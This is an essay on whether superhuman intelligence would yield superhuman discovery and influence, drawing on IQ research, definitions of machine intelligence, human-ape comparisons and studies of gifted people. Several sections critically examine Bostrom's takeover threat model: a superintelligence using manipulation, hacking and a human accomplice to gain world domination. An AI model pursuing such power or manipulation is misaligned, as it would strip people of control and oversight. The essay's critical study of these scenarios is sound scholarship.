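# Would greater-than-human intelligence bring superhuman discovery and influence?

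## What does it mean to exceed human intelligence, and what is said to follow?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea predates current AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) described a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the concept its now common definition in *Superintelligence*.

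Good expected such a system to design still better machines. Bostrom expected it to invent, persuade and plan so well that it might take control of the world. These effects would depend on more than the system's intelligence, though how much more is disputed. The dispute is partly due to the word "intelligence", which has a fairly settled meaning in the study of people but a much less settled one in the study of machines.

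### Ranking people

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child's results with those of other children of the same age. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the standard modern tests back to Binet's. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tasks look unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the statistical factor behind these correlations g, for general intelligence. An IQ test estimates g by sampling several abilities.

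Psychologists disagree about what g is. Howard Gardner holds that people have several separate intelligences, such as musical and spatial intelligence. A popular compromise puts g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it. Intelligence test scores are among the most stable in psychology and predict school results well. But g describes differences between people. It comes from correlations across a human population, and those correlations may not hold for animals or machines.

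An IQ score is a rank within such a population. Test makers fit the raw results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15, so that

IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a person stands above or below the average. A score of 130 puts someone in roughly the top 2 per cent. A score of 200 would mark one person in about 76 billion, which is already many more people than are alive. For an IQ of 10,000, z comes to 660, and the corresponding rarity is one in a number with more than 94,000 digits. No population could contain a person with that rank, so the score describes nobody.

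"Ten times as intelligent" has no meaning on the IQ scale because the scale has no true zero. The average is 100 by convention. If psychologists had set it at 500, someone who scores 130 would score 530 instead, and would be 6 per cent above average rather than 30 per cent, with the same ability. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. The original intelligence quotient was a ratio of mental age to actual age, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists have since given up the notion of mental age.

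Bostrom imagines a machine with an IQ of 6,455. He writes that we would have no idea what it could do and could not even be sure that it had the general intelligence of a normal adult, since it might only be a bundle of algorithms for solving test questions. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but they deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. Even if puzzle-solving goes along with wider abilities in people, it may not in a machine.

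### Two definitions for machines

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would apply to a dog, a person or a program. They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In the formal version an agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward, over and over. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect across all computable environments:

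Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ an environment, V the total reward the agent can expect there, and K the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute the sum exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it only asymptotically computable and say that it is hard to build a practical test from it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data.

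This measure gives almost no weight to environments that take a very long program to describe, such as a laboratory full of living cells or a sceptical electorate. That matters for forecasts because an agent could, in principle, score very high and still be poor at biology or politics.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill is the output of this process. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at a task while hardly generalising, and on Chollet's account such a system is not very intelligent. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency,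 but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

The difference between the two definitions matters when predicting the consequences of greater-than-human intelligence. A program that needed a million times more examples than a person to learn how to persuade would be a slow learner by Chollet's standard, but once it had learned, its listeners would be no less persuaded. Chollet's measure bears more directly on how well a system handles problems for which no examples exist, as in much of scientific research.

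### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a very large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population and the same means of communication as Earth. If one person in 10 billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than elephants or chimpanzees.

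Speed helps most with long chains of steps that a mind must take in order, but the outside world does not speed up too. To a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, and a month-long experiment would seem to last more than eight centuries. Having many minds helps when they can split a problem into parts and check each part separately. According to Bostrom, problems with so many interlocking parts that nobody can solve them piecemeal would require higher-quality thinking, and he suspects that these include some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategy.

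*Superintelligence 5*, the notes to an online reading group on the book, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The notes give no figure for quality, because it is not obvious what multiplying it by ten would mean. The two forms we can measure resemble things we already know, faster work and bigger teams, but the bolder forecasts depend mostly on quality, for which we have no unit.

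Bostrom adds that the three forms have the same "indirect reach", since any of them could in time build the others. This long-run claim leaves open how much each form could do before building the others.

### What intelligence does not include

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that reasons about as well as a good graduate student, gives them every paper in a field, and connects them to an automated laboratory. The copies might well produce more research than any university department, even though none would be more intelligent than the student. The gain would come from the number of copies, their knowledge, and their access to equipment. Psychologists already make part of this distinction when they separate fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up.

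In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking power holds progress back. He argues that even if the smartest physicists became 1,000 times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. "1,000 times smarter" is no more meaningful than an IQ of 10,000, but his point about the collider doesn't depend on it. Kelly does accept that a very capable AI would speed up science.

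Kelly treats data and equipment as limits that thinking cannot remove, whereas Bostrom expects a good enough thinker to acquire them. Bostrom grants that a superintelligence would at some point need a way to act physically, but he thinks one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to get it through its preparations, and that it could get the rest through work, theft or persuasion. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about which view fits which resource, since money is easier to get by persuasion than ten years of data on how people age.

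### The inference, step by step

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", each of which a system has if it excels sufficiently at a strategically important task:

- intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence or that of other systems);
- strategizing;
- social manipulation, which includes persuasion;
- hacking;
- technology research;
- economic productivity.

He writes that a full superintelligence would have all six. The argument below uses the ones that concern discovery and influence.

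1. Some system greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. Research, persuasion and strategic planning are cognitive tasks.
3. The system is therefore far better than the best humans at research, persuasion and planning.
4. It therefore makes far more discoveries, changes far more minds and defeats human opponents far more often.
5. These successes give great power to the system, or to whoever controls it.

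Bostrom thinks a project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough to let it achieve complete world domination.

Step 1 is a supposition. Step 2 is a matter of classification, and few people would dispute it, although all three activities also involve more than thinking. Step 3 then follows from the definition, apart from the small gap left by the word "nearly". Anyone who grants that a system is superintelligent but doubts that it would be better than humans at persuasion is either contradicting themselves or using a different definition.

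Step 4 does not follow in this way. The definition ranks the machine above the human but does not establish what the difference in skill brings about. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a competent child, because the child already plays as well as the game allows. Chess leaves far more room to improve on a good amateur. Whether winning over a voter or finding a drug is more like noughts and crosses or more like chess is an empirical question. Step 5 is empirical too, since power also depends on how other people respond.

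Good's argument has the same structure. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that by definition surpasses us in all such activities can design better machines than we can. Good then concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but this requires a further premise about the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by one unit on some scale, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine builds a better successor, forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. The definition also allows the improvements to grow, in which case there would be an explosion.

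Bostrom recognizes part of this difficulty. He lists tasks instead of using a general scale of machine ability, because a superhuman score on such a scale would leave us "unenlightened" about what the system could achieve in practice. But a system counts as having a superpower on his list if it is good enough at the task, so the list is not evidence that more intelligence makes a system good enough. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala comes closer to a research question by asking how much better than humans AI could become at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions best further its goals. An economist would ask about the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much more of an outcome a little more intelligence produces when everything else is held fixed. That return may be large for one outcome and close to zero for another.

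### Uneven minds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that abilities have to rise together, which is another assumption in the steps above. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman performance on some tasks with subhuman performance on others. Even within one field, it can mix unusual insight with errors that few people would make. One of their examples is image classifiers, which identify objects under a huge range of conditions but will mislabel a picture after a change that people can't see. They compare this to human susceptibility to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

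Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI still struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to match human dexterity, but outdid people at tasks such as absorbing vast amounts of text. They gave these as examples, without measurements, and particular gaps like these can close within months.

They also make the stronger claim that no single scale of intelligence exists. There are too many possible goals and environments, and anyone who combines them into one number has to choose how to weight them. A system might score 3.56 on one reasonable model and something very different on another that is just as reasonable. This is an objection to any forecast that extends a single line upwards from mouse to human to machine. It is a weaker objection to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because the weights stop mattering if one system beats another at practically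 every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that outcome is unlikely as long as machines and brains are built differently. Kelly also thinks it is unlikely, arguing that engineers always face trade-offs and that no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. These are reasons to expect gaps in a machine's abilities, but neither shows that the gaps will be in research, persuasion or planning, where they would matter most for discovery and influence.

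Bostrom again appeals to indirect reach to address uneven abilities. An early AI might resemble a gifted programmer with no social sense, but if it were good enough at improving AI systems, it could build the skills it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. He allows for exceptions, such as an engineering AI that designs revolutionary technology but can do little else, or a vast collective of human-like minds that is enormously productive but no good at strategy. He leaves open how long such a system would stay lopsided.

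## Does the gap between humans and apes show what more intelligence would bring?

Nobody has encountered a mind that surpasses humans as far as humans surpass chimpanzees, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees is the nearest thing to a precedent. Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, yet humans largely decide whether they have forests to live in, and they have no comparable power over us. If a difference in brains explains this, a further difference of the same kind might give a machine similar power over humans.

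### The argument from one species

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has done the most to popularise this argument. His essay *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins five million years ago, when predators had claws, prey had armour and venom, and no species had a decisive advantage. Our ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, and Yudkowsky writes that an observer would have thought it absurd that their descendants might one day melt metal, manipulate DNA or walk on the Moon. He attributes all of these achievements to intelligence.

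He rejects the objection that success also takes charisma, money or guns. Charisma comes from the brain, he replies, and people invented money and guns. By the same reasoning, people worked out how to build the collider that Kelly's physicists need, although it took them centuries of experiments.

In another essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near its left end. Distance along the line represents difference in brain design. The village idiot and Einstein almost touch because they have the same brain parts and differ at most by some minor genetic tweaks, while the chimpanzee is much further from both. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

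Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things. Einstein contributed far more to physics than his neighbours did, with a brain much like theirs. Hofstadter's placement arguably supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it implies that small changes to a brain can make a great difference to discovery. The diagram has no scale for achievement, and it has the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel find in any attempt to place intelligence on a single line. Yudkowsky fills the empty right-hand side with planet-sized minds from science fiction, and admits that this is generalising from fiction.

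Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) has a more careful argument, based on energy. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If more thinking had little further value, brains should then shrink over the generations. Hominid brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky infers that, as modern humans evolved, extra thinking kept bringing enough benefit to justify the energy it used.

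The benefit, however, was more surviving offspring, which is a poor measure of discovery. Yudkowsky points out that the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly the cleverest person ever, had one child. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests no strong recent selection for bigger brains. The argument rules out sharply falling returns along the path to humans, but it doesn't quantify the return on a further step.

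### Knowledge that nobody invented alone

Researchers on cultural evolution instead explain human success by the tools and practices that people have accumulated over many generations. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that no individual is nearly smart enough to work out how to survive in even one habitat. Henrich developed the case in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

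Their best-known evidence is the fate of stranded explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out for the Arctic with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". About sixty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

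Henrich and McElreath describe a similar case in Australia in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. In 1860 Robert Burke and three companions left their base camp at Cooper's Creek for the north coast with five camels, a horse and twelve weeks of supplies. They ran short on the way back and began to eat the animals. Burke and two of the others died. Aboriginal people routinely lived in the same country, partly because they knew how to detoxify the local seeds.

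In these cases, knowledge differs but intelligence does not. Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik, so their deaths are good evidence that intelligence can fail without local knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how a more intelligent party would have done. The groups also differed in size, and Franklin's 129 men all needed food at once in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. A wiser commander might have asked the Inuit for advice. Henrich says in a Maclean's interview that Franklin would not consult them because he thought them ignorant savages.

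The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer example. In the 1820s, an epidemic seems to have killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. For about 40 years afterwards, the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, so they could not hunt caribou. They remembered these tools and badly needed them, but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing skills. The Polar Inuit adopted these skills at once, and their numbers grew.

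Boyd and colleagues also explain how good designs can arise without anyone understanding them. A hunter sees that his uncle's bow shoots further and copies its thickness, its taper and the plait of its sinew, although only the plait matters. If many people copy the most successful hunters, the useful plait spreads anyway. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that carry toxins, but women who follow the same taboos give quite different reasons.

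### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If their main advantage is in learning from others, young children should outperform apes mostly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions with 16 physical and social tasks in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, involved space, quantity and causes. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution after watching it.

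| Group | Number | Age in years | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | 2.5 | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 3 to 21 | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 3 to 10 | about 59% | 33–36% |

The percentages mean little by themselves because guessing succeeds more often on some tasks than on others, so the pattern across tasks matters more. Children and chimpanzees did equally well overall in the physical domain. The chimpanzees were better at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities, while the children were better at judging causes before they acted. The children did far better in the social domain.

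The result fits the cultural account, but the study compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much older. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old. Equal scores at these ages do not imply equal scores in adulthood, and a general advantage that develops late in childhood would not appear in toddlers' scores. The children had also been using language for about a year.

There are also doubts about the social scores. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* reviews a set of ape–child comparisons and finds that in all of them only the apes were in cages, and that the groups also differed in preparation and age. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave Herrmann's tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. Monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, so the battery may be poor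 at detecting differences in general ability.

### Culture needs minds that can hold it

Even if we take Herrmann's scores at face value, the children's lead was cognitive, because watching a demonstration and working out what the demonstrator intends both depend on the brain. Henrich's own model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* makes the pace of technological change depend on people's cognitive capacities for social learning as well as on group size. Yudkowsky thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years.

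Yudkowsky raises the objection to his own argument that culture may have been a one-time gain. A species can cross the threshold of accumulating knowledge only once, so a more intelligent successor might gain much less. He answers that humans may be barely over that threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, through speech, writing and years of practice, whereas an AI could copy itself along with everything it had learned. He also notes a possible reply, that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. He doubts that such a young species has already passed all the important thresholds, but he has no measurement to settle the question.

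An AI also starts with a written record that people needed millennia to build. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* compares training a language model on text to a child's imitation of its elders. The essay's conclusion is still sceptical, because a learner that has absorbed the whole record must get new knowledge by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human Go in days, but it could play endless practice games against itself, and much of the real world offers no such supply of practice. The essay goes too far when it puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none", a claim that Boyd and colleagues do not make.

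Under the cultural account, AI could therefore still be powerful, but its power would depend heavily on how many copies were learning, how well they shared their results and how much contact they had with the world. In Bostrom's terms, that favours collective superintelligence over quality superintelligence.

### Is there room above von Neumann?

None of this would matter much if humans were already close to the highest possible intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees no reason to think that we are close to a limit, but also little reason to think that any limit lies far above us. Yudkowsky notes that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and estimates that thinking could physically run at least a million times faster. Limits on the quality of thinking are harder to estimate.

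The physicist Stephen Hsu offers an argument from genetics. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, assumes that a large number N of genetic variants affect cognitive ability and that their effects roughly add up. Each person carries a more or less random selection of them. By the statistics of random draws, one standard deviation of ability then corresponds to about √N extra favourable variants. Hsu puts N at roughly 10,000, so a standard deviation is worth about 100 variants. He supposes that von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, which would have taken about 600 more favourable variants than usual. Someone with nearly all of them would be about

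N / √N = √N = 100

standard deviations up. Chance would practically never produce such a person, which is why history contains none.

The figure of 100 doesn't account for how common the favourable variants already are. In Hsu's worked example, the average person has 9,000 of them and lacks only 1,000, and one standard deviation is about 32 variants. Supplying the missing 1,000 would then add about 30 standard deviations, which is still five times von Neumann's lead. The estimate of N is also uncertain, because the noise in Hsu's data was larger than the signal. But the room for improvement shrinks only with the square root of N, so a quarter as many variants would leave half as much room.

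The argument depends most on the assumption that the effects of gene variants add up. Relatives have similar test scores roughly in proportion to the genes they share, which supports this assumption within the normal range. Far outside that range, variants that each help a little might stop helping, or do harm in combination. Hsu answers with examples from breeding. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. After more than 100 generations of selection, high-oil and low-oil strains of maize differ by 32 times the original standard deviation. But breeders selected the two strains in opposite directions, so neither changed by the full 32 standard deviations, and oil content is a simpler trait than reasoning.

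Even if Hsu is right, his result applies only to whatever the tests measure. Thirty standard deviations above the mean is an IQ of 550, a score that means as little as an IQ of 10,000. Hsu himself calls high ability "necessary but certainly not sufficient" for success in research. Showing how far achievement keeps rising with ability among real people would require separate evidence.

### One transition, and a slow one

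*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) puts the human population 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand, compared with more than eight billion now. Farming, writing, vaccines and the Moon landings all came in the last small fraction of our species' history, when people's brains were probably much like those of their foraging ancestors. Most of the gap in power between chimpanzees and humans therefore opened after the human brain had changed. The brain mattered, since chimpanzees had just as long and developed none of these things, but its effects took a very long time to appear.

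Klotz objects that it is circular to judge intelligence by dominance and technology, since those are what our species is good at. Judged by survival, horseshoe crabs have done better, having existed for more than 450 million years. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls intelligence the best of all adaptations, but it has less force here, because discovery and control are the outcomes in question.

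The human case shows that a mind can come to dominate without natural weapons or ready-made resources. It also suggests that a gain in intelligence need not require an enormous increase in hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size, with better organisation, was enough. But brains, language and population all grew along the way, and we can't tell from a single case how much each contributed. We would need to know that to forecast what a further gain in intelligence would bring. A forecast would also have to account for resistance. Chimpanzees could not read our plans or pass on warnings about us, whereas an AI would face people with libraries, armies and computers of their own. The conquests of large societies by small groups of Europeans are a closer comparison, but both sides had the same kind of brain.

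## Among people, does higher ability keep bringing more discovery?

Nobody can test a mind beyond the human range, but researchers can test children and count their doctorates, patents and papers decades later. Such studies help to check the popular claim that intelligence helps people achieve more only up to an IQ of about 120, after which other qualities decide who succeeds. If that were true, the roughly 9 per cent of people above that score would already have all the intelligence that is useful for discovery, and a machine could discover more than they do only through some other advantage, such as working faster or running as many copies.

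### The threshold at 120

The claim that intelligence stops mattering once a person has enough of it comes from research on creativity. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* traces it to the idea that high intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for high creativity. Some psychologists inferred the claim from that idea, but it doesn't follow. Money is necessary but not sufficient for building a hospital, and a larger budget still buys a larger hospital.

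Tests of creative thinking give the claim mixed support at best. Divergent thinking tests ask people to come up with many different ideas, such as uses for a brick, which is very different from making a discovery. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* describes an earlier meta-analysis in which the correlation between IQ and scores on these tests was 0.235 for IQs below 120 and 0.201 for IQs above 120, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

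Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no point at which higher ability scores stopped helping. They used four representative studies covering 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the oldest dating from 1957, and compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. A straight-line relationship with ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation between people, depending on the outcome. Allowing the line to curve explained an extra 0.1 of a percentage point on average, and nearly all of the curved effects were either negligible or failed to recur in other cohorts.

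A representative sample of this size should contain about 4,400 people with IQs above 120, enough to reveal a plateau there, but only about 65 above 145, so a bend at that level could go unnoticed. The outcomes were also fairly ordinary, and the differences between a good physicist and a great one may hardly affect a person's health or chance of a decent job. Even the strongest relationship accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

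### Differences within the top 1 per cent

Most tests can't rank people at the top, because too many of them get nearly every question right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided this problem by giving 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test designed for 17- and 18-year-olds. If the researchers had waited until the children were 17, almost all of them would have scored near the maximum.

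In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) review what became of these children. The top 1 per cent begins at an IQ of about 135, and they calculate that it contains more than a third of the range of human ability. They divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into four groups by score and compared their careers more than 25 years later. Those in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have doctorates, patents, scientific or literary publications, and high incomes. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2 per cent earn a doctorate and about 1 per cent hold a patent. Similar gaps remained when researchers compared people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing, so better universities can't fully explain them.

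Children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning achieved even more. In one group of 320, 44 per cent earned doctorates and 15 per cent held patents. In another group of 259, 37 per cent earned doctorates and 9 per cent held patents. Most members of each group did not earn a doctorate, and a larger majority held no patent, despite estimated IQs of around 160 or more.

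The kind of ability also matters. Of 563 participants who took extra tests of spatial reasoning, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by the age of 48. Those with patents had tended to be stronger at spatial than at verbal reasoning, while those who published in the humanities or social sciences showed the opposite pattern. Mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variation in which field people contributed to, and spatial scores explained another 7.5 percentage points.

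The rise seen among gifted American children also appears in Finland, where the army tests most young men. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites research on patents by Aghion and colleagues, in which about 7 per cent of the men with the highest visuospatial score were inventors, compared with under 1 per cent of those below the median. Ability makes a large difference to the odds of inventing something, though most of the top scorers were not inventors.

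### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six hard problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. After adjusting for country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.3 to 4.5 per cent more citations, depending on the version of the analysis.

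Ten points is a little less than one standard deviation. Because the percentages compound, someone who scored ten points more than another participant would on average have

1.026¹⁰ ≈ 1.29 times the publications and 1.045¹⁰ ≈ 1.55 times the citations,

or 29 per cent and 55 per cent more. These figures are approximate, since Agarwal and Gaule used logarithms and had to add one to every count to include people with no publications. Ten points also went with a rise of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a mathematics doctorate, in a group where 22 per cent had one.

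The link between scores and later output does not seem to arise only because high scorers are more likely to become mathematicians. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) found that among the 1,023 participants with a mathematics doctorate, each additional point was still associated with about 2 per cent more publications and 4 per cent more citations. Comparing people just above and below medal cut-offs helps separate the effect of early success from that of talent. In 2000, for example, a score of 30 earned a gold medal and a score of 29 a silver, so people on either side of the line had nearly the same talent but different prizes. Across many such cut-offs, the better medal made no detectable difference to later careers, although the estimates were imprecise.

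The gap looks widest for exceptional work. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But only about 0.2 per cent of the participants, roughly ten people, won it, so the ratio could easily have been quite different. Scores on the hardest problems also predicted later success better than scores on the easier ones.

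Olympiad scores alone explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations. Part of the reason may be that Olympiad problems have known solutions that a contestant can find within hours, whereas a researcher also has to choose a problem and may not know whether it can be solved. The scores also reflect both practice and innate ability, which Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate.

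Opportunity also makes a large difference. Agarwal and Gaule report that participants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. These percentages are read directly from logarithms, and the exact figures are about 29 and 43 per cent. In the earlier version, coming from a low-income country was associated with as large a drop in the chance of a doctorate as scoring 15 points lower, which is more than a standard deviation. Participants from poorer countries took fewer doctorates at home and no more abroad, and the shortfall was partly related to weak mathematics departments at home. Agarwal and Gaule accept that other explanations are possible. For example, pupils in poorer countries may compete to get into university rather than out of love for mathematics.

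### The laureates Terman missed

In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom the project had rejected because they scored too low, each won the prize in physics. According to an article in Nautilus, the successful men in Terman's group had much the same IQs as the unsuccessful ones, so intelligence did not determine who succeeded.

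Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, blame the rarity of Nobel Prizes and the height of Terman's cut-off. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that one person in 100,000 wins a Nobel Prize, which is generous, and that children in the top 1 per cent by IQ are fifty times as likely to win as people in general. A group of 1,528 such children, the size of Terman's, could then expect

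1,528 × 50 / 100,000 ≈ 0.76 prizes,

and would have nearly an even chance of winning none. The top 1 per cent would produce half of all laureates, and the other half would come from children whom Terman would have turned away. Even an enormous advantage from high IQ is therefore compatible with what happened to his group.

*Genius Revisited Revisited* makes a similar argument about Hunter College Elementary School in New York, which selected pupils by IQ. Its former pupils were well paid and highly educated, but none had achieved anything on the level of a Nobel Prize. The essay adds that a very high score at an early age is usually partly due to luck, so children who get one are, on average, less exceptional as adults. This regression to the mean implies that the school had fewer extremely able people than its entrance scores suggested.

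The similar IQs of Terman's successful and unsuccessful men have another explanation. Anyone who studies only high scorers leaves very little variation in ability with which to explain anything, a problem that statisticians call range restriction. If ability and achievement have correlation r in the whole population, their correlation in a selected group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the standard deviation of ability in the group divided by that in the population. The formula assumes that a straight line describes the relationship throughout. Within the top 1 per cent, most people are only just above the cut-off, and the standard deviation of IQ is about 4.7 points instead of 15, so u is 0.31. A correlation of 0.5 in the population then falls to about 0.18. Ability explains 25 per cent of the variation in achievement across the population but only 3 per cent within the group,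 although an extra IQ point is worth exactly as much in both. A small study could easily miss a correlation of 0.18. Lubinski and Benbow's samples were large, and they counted achievements rare enough to separate very able people from one another.

### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Some evidence does show a plateau, though for wages rather than discoveries. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

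Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able high earners are, but the returns to ability depend on how much highly able people earn. The two can differ because very able people are rare. About 14 per cent of people are between one and two standard deviations above average, and about 0.14 per cent are more than three above, a ratio of 100 to one. Even if each person in the rarer group were 20 times as likely to reach the top of the pay scale, the larger group would still outnumber them there by five to one. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which early luck makes later success more likely. In that model, the most successful people can be less skilled on average than the moderately successful, even though skill always improves a person's chances.

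Neighbouring countries do not show the plateau. Terviö repeated the analysis on Finnish men of the same ages who had taken similar tests. The results closely matched Sweden's for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but among the top 10 per cent the Finnish curve grew steeper instead of flattening. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then found the same pattern in Finland and Norway, using data on over 350,000 men in each country. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), they report that men with the lowest scores are almost absent among the top earners.

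Terviö calls the difference between Sweden and Finland a mystery. The Swedish scale has only nine grades, and on the standard definition the top grade covers everyone above an IQ of about 126, so it can't distinguish a clever man from an exceptional one. This ceiling probably didn't create the Swedish plateau, because Finland's nine-grade scale shows no plateau and a finer Finnish score gives nearly the same curve. Terviö suggests that future high earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously, or that the two countries separate earnings from investment income differently, but he has no evidence yet for either explanation.

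### Why a few researchers produce so much

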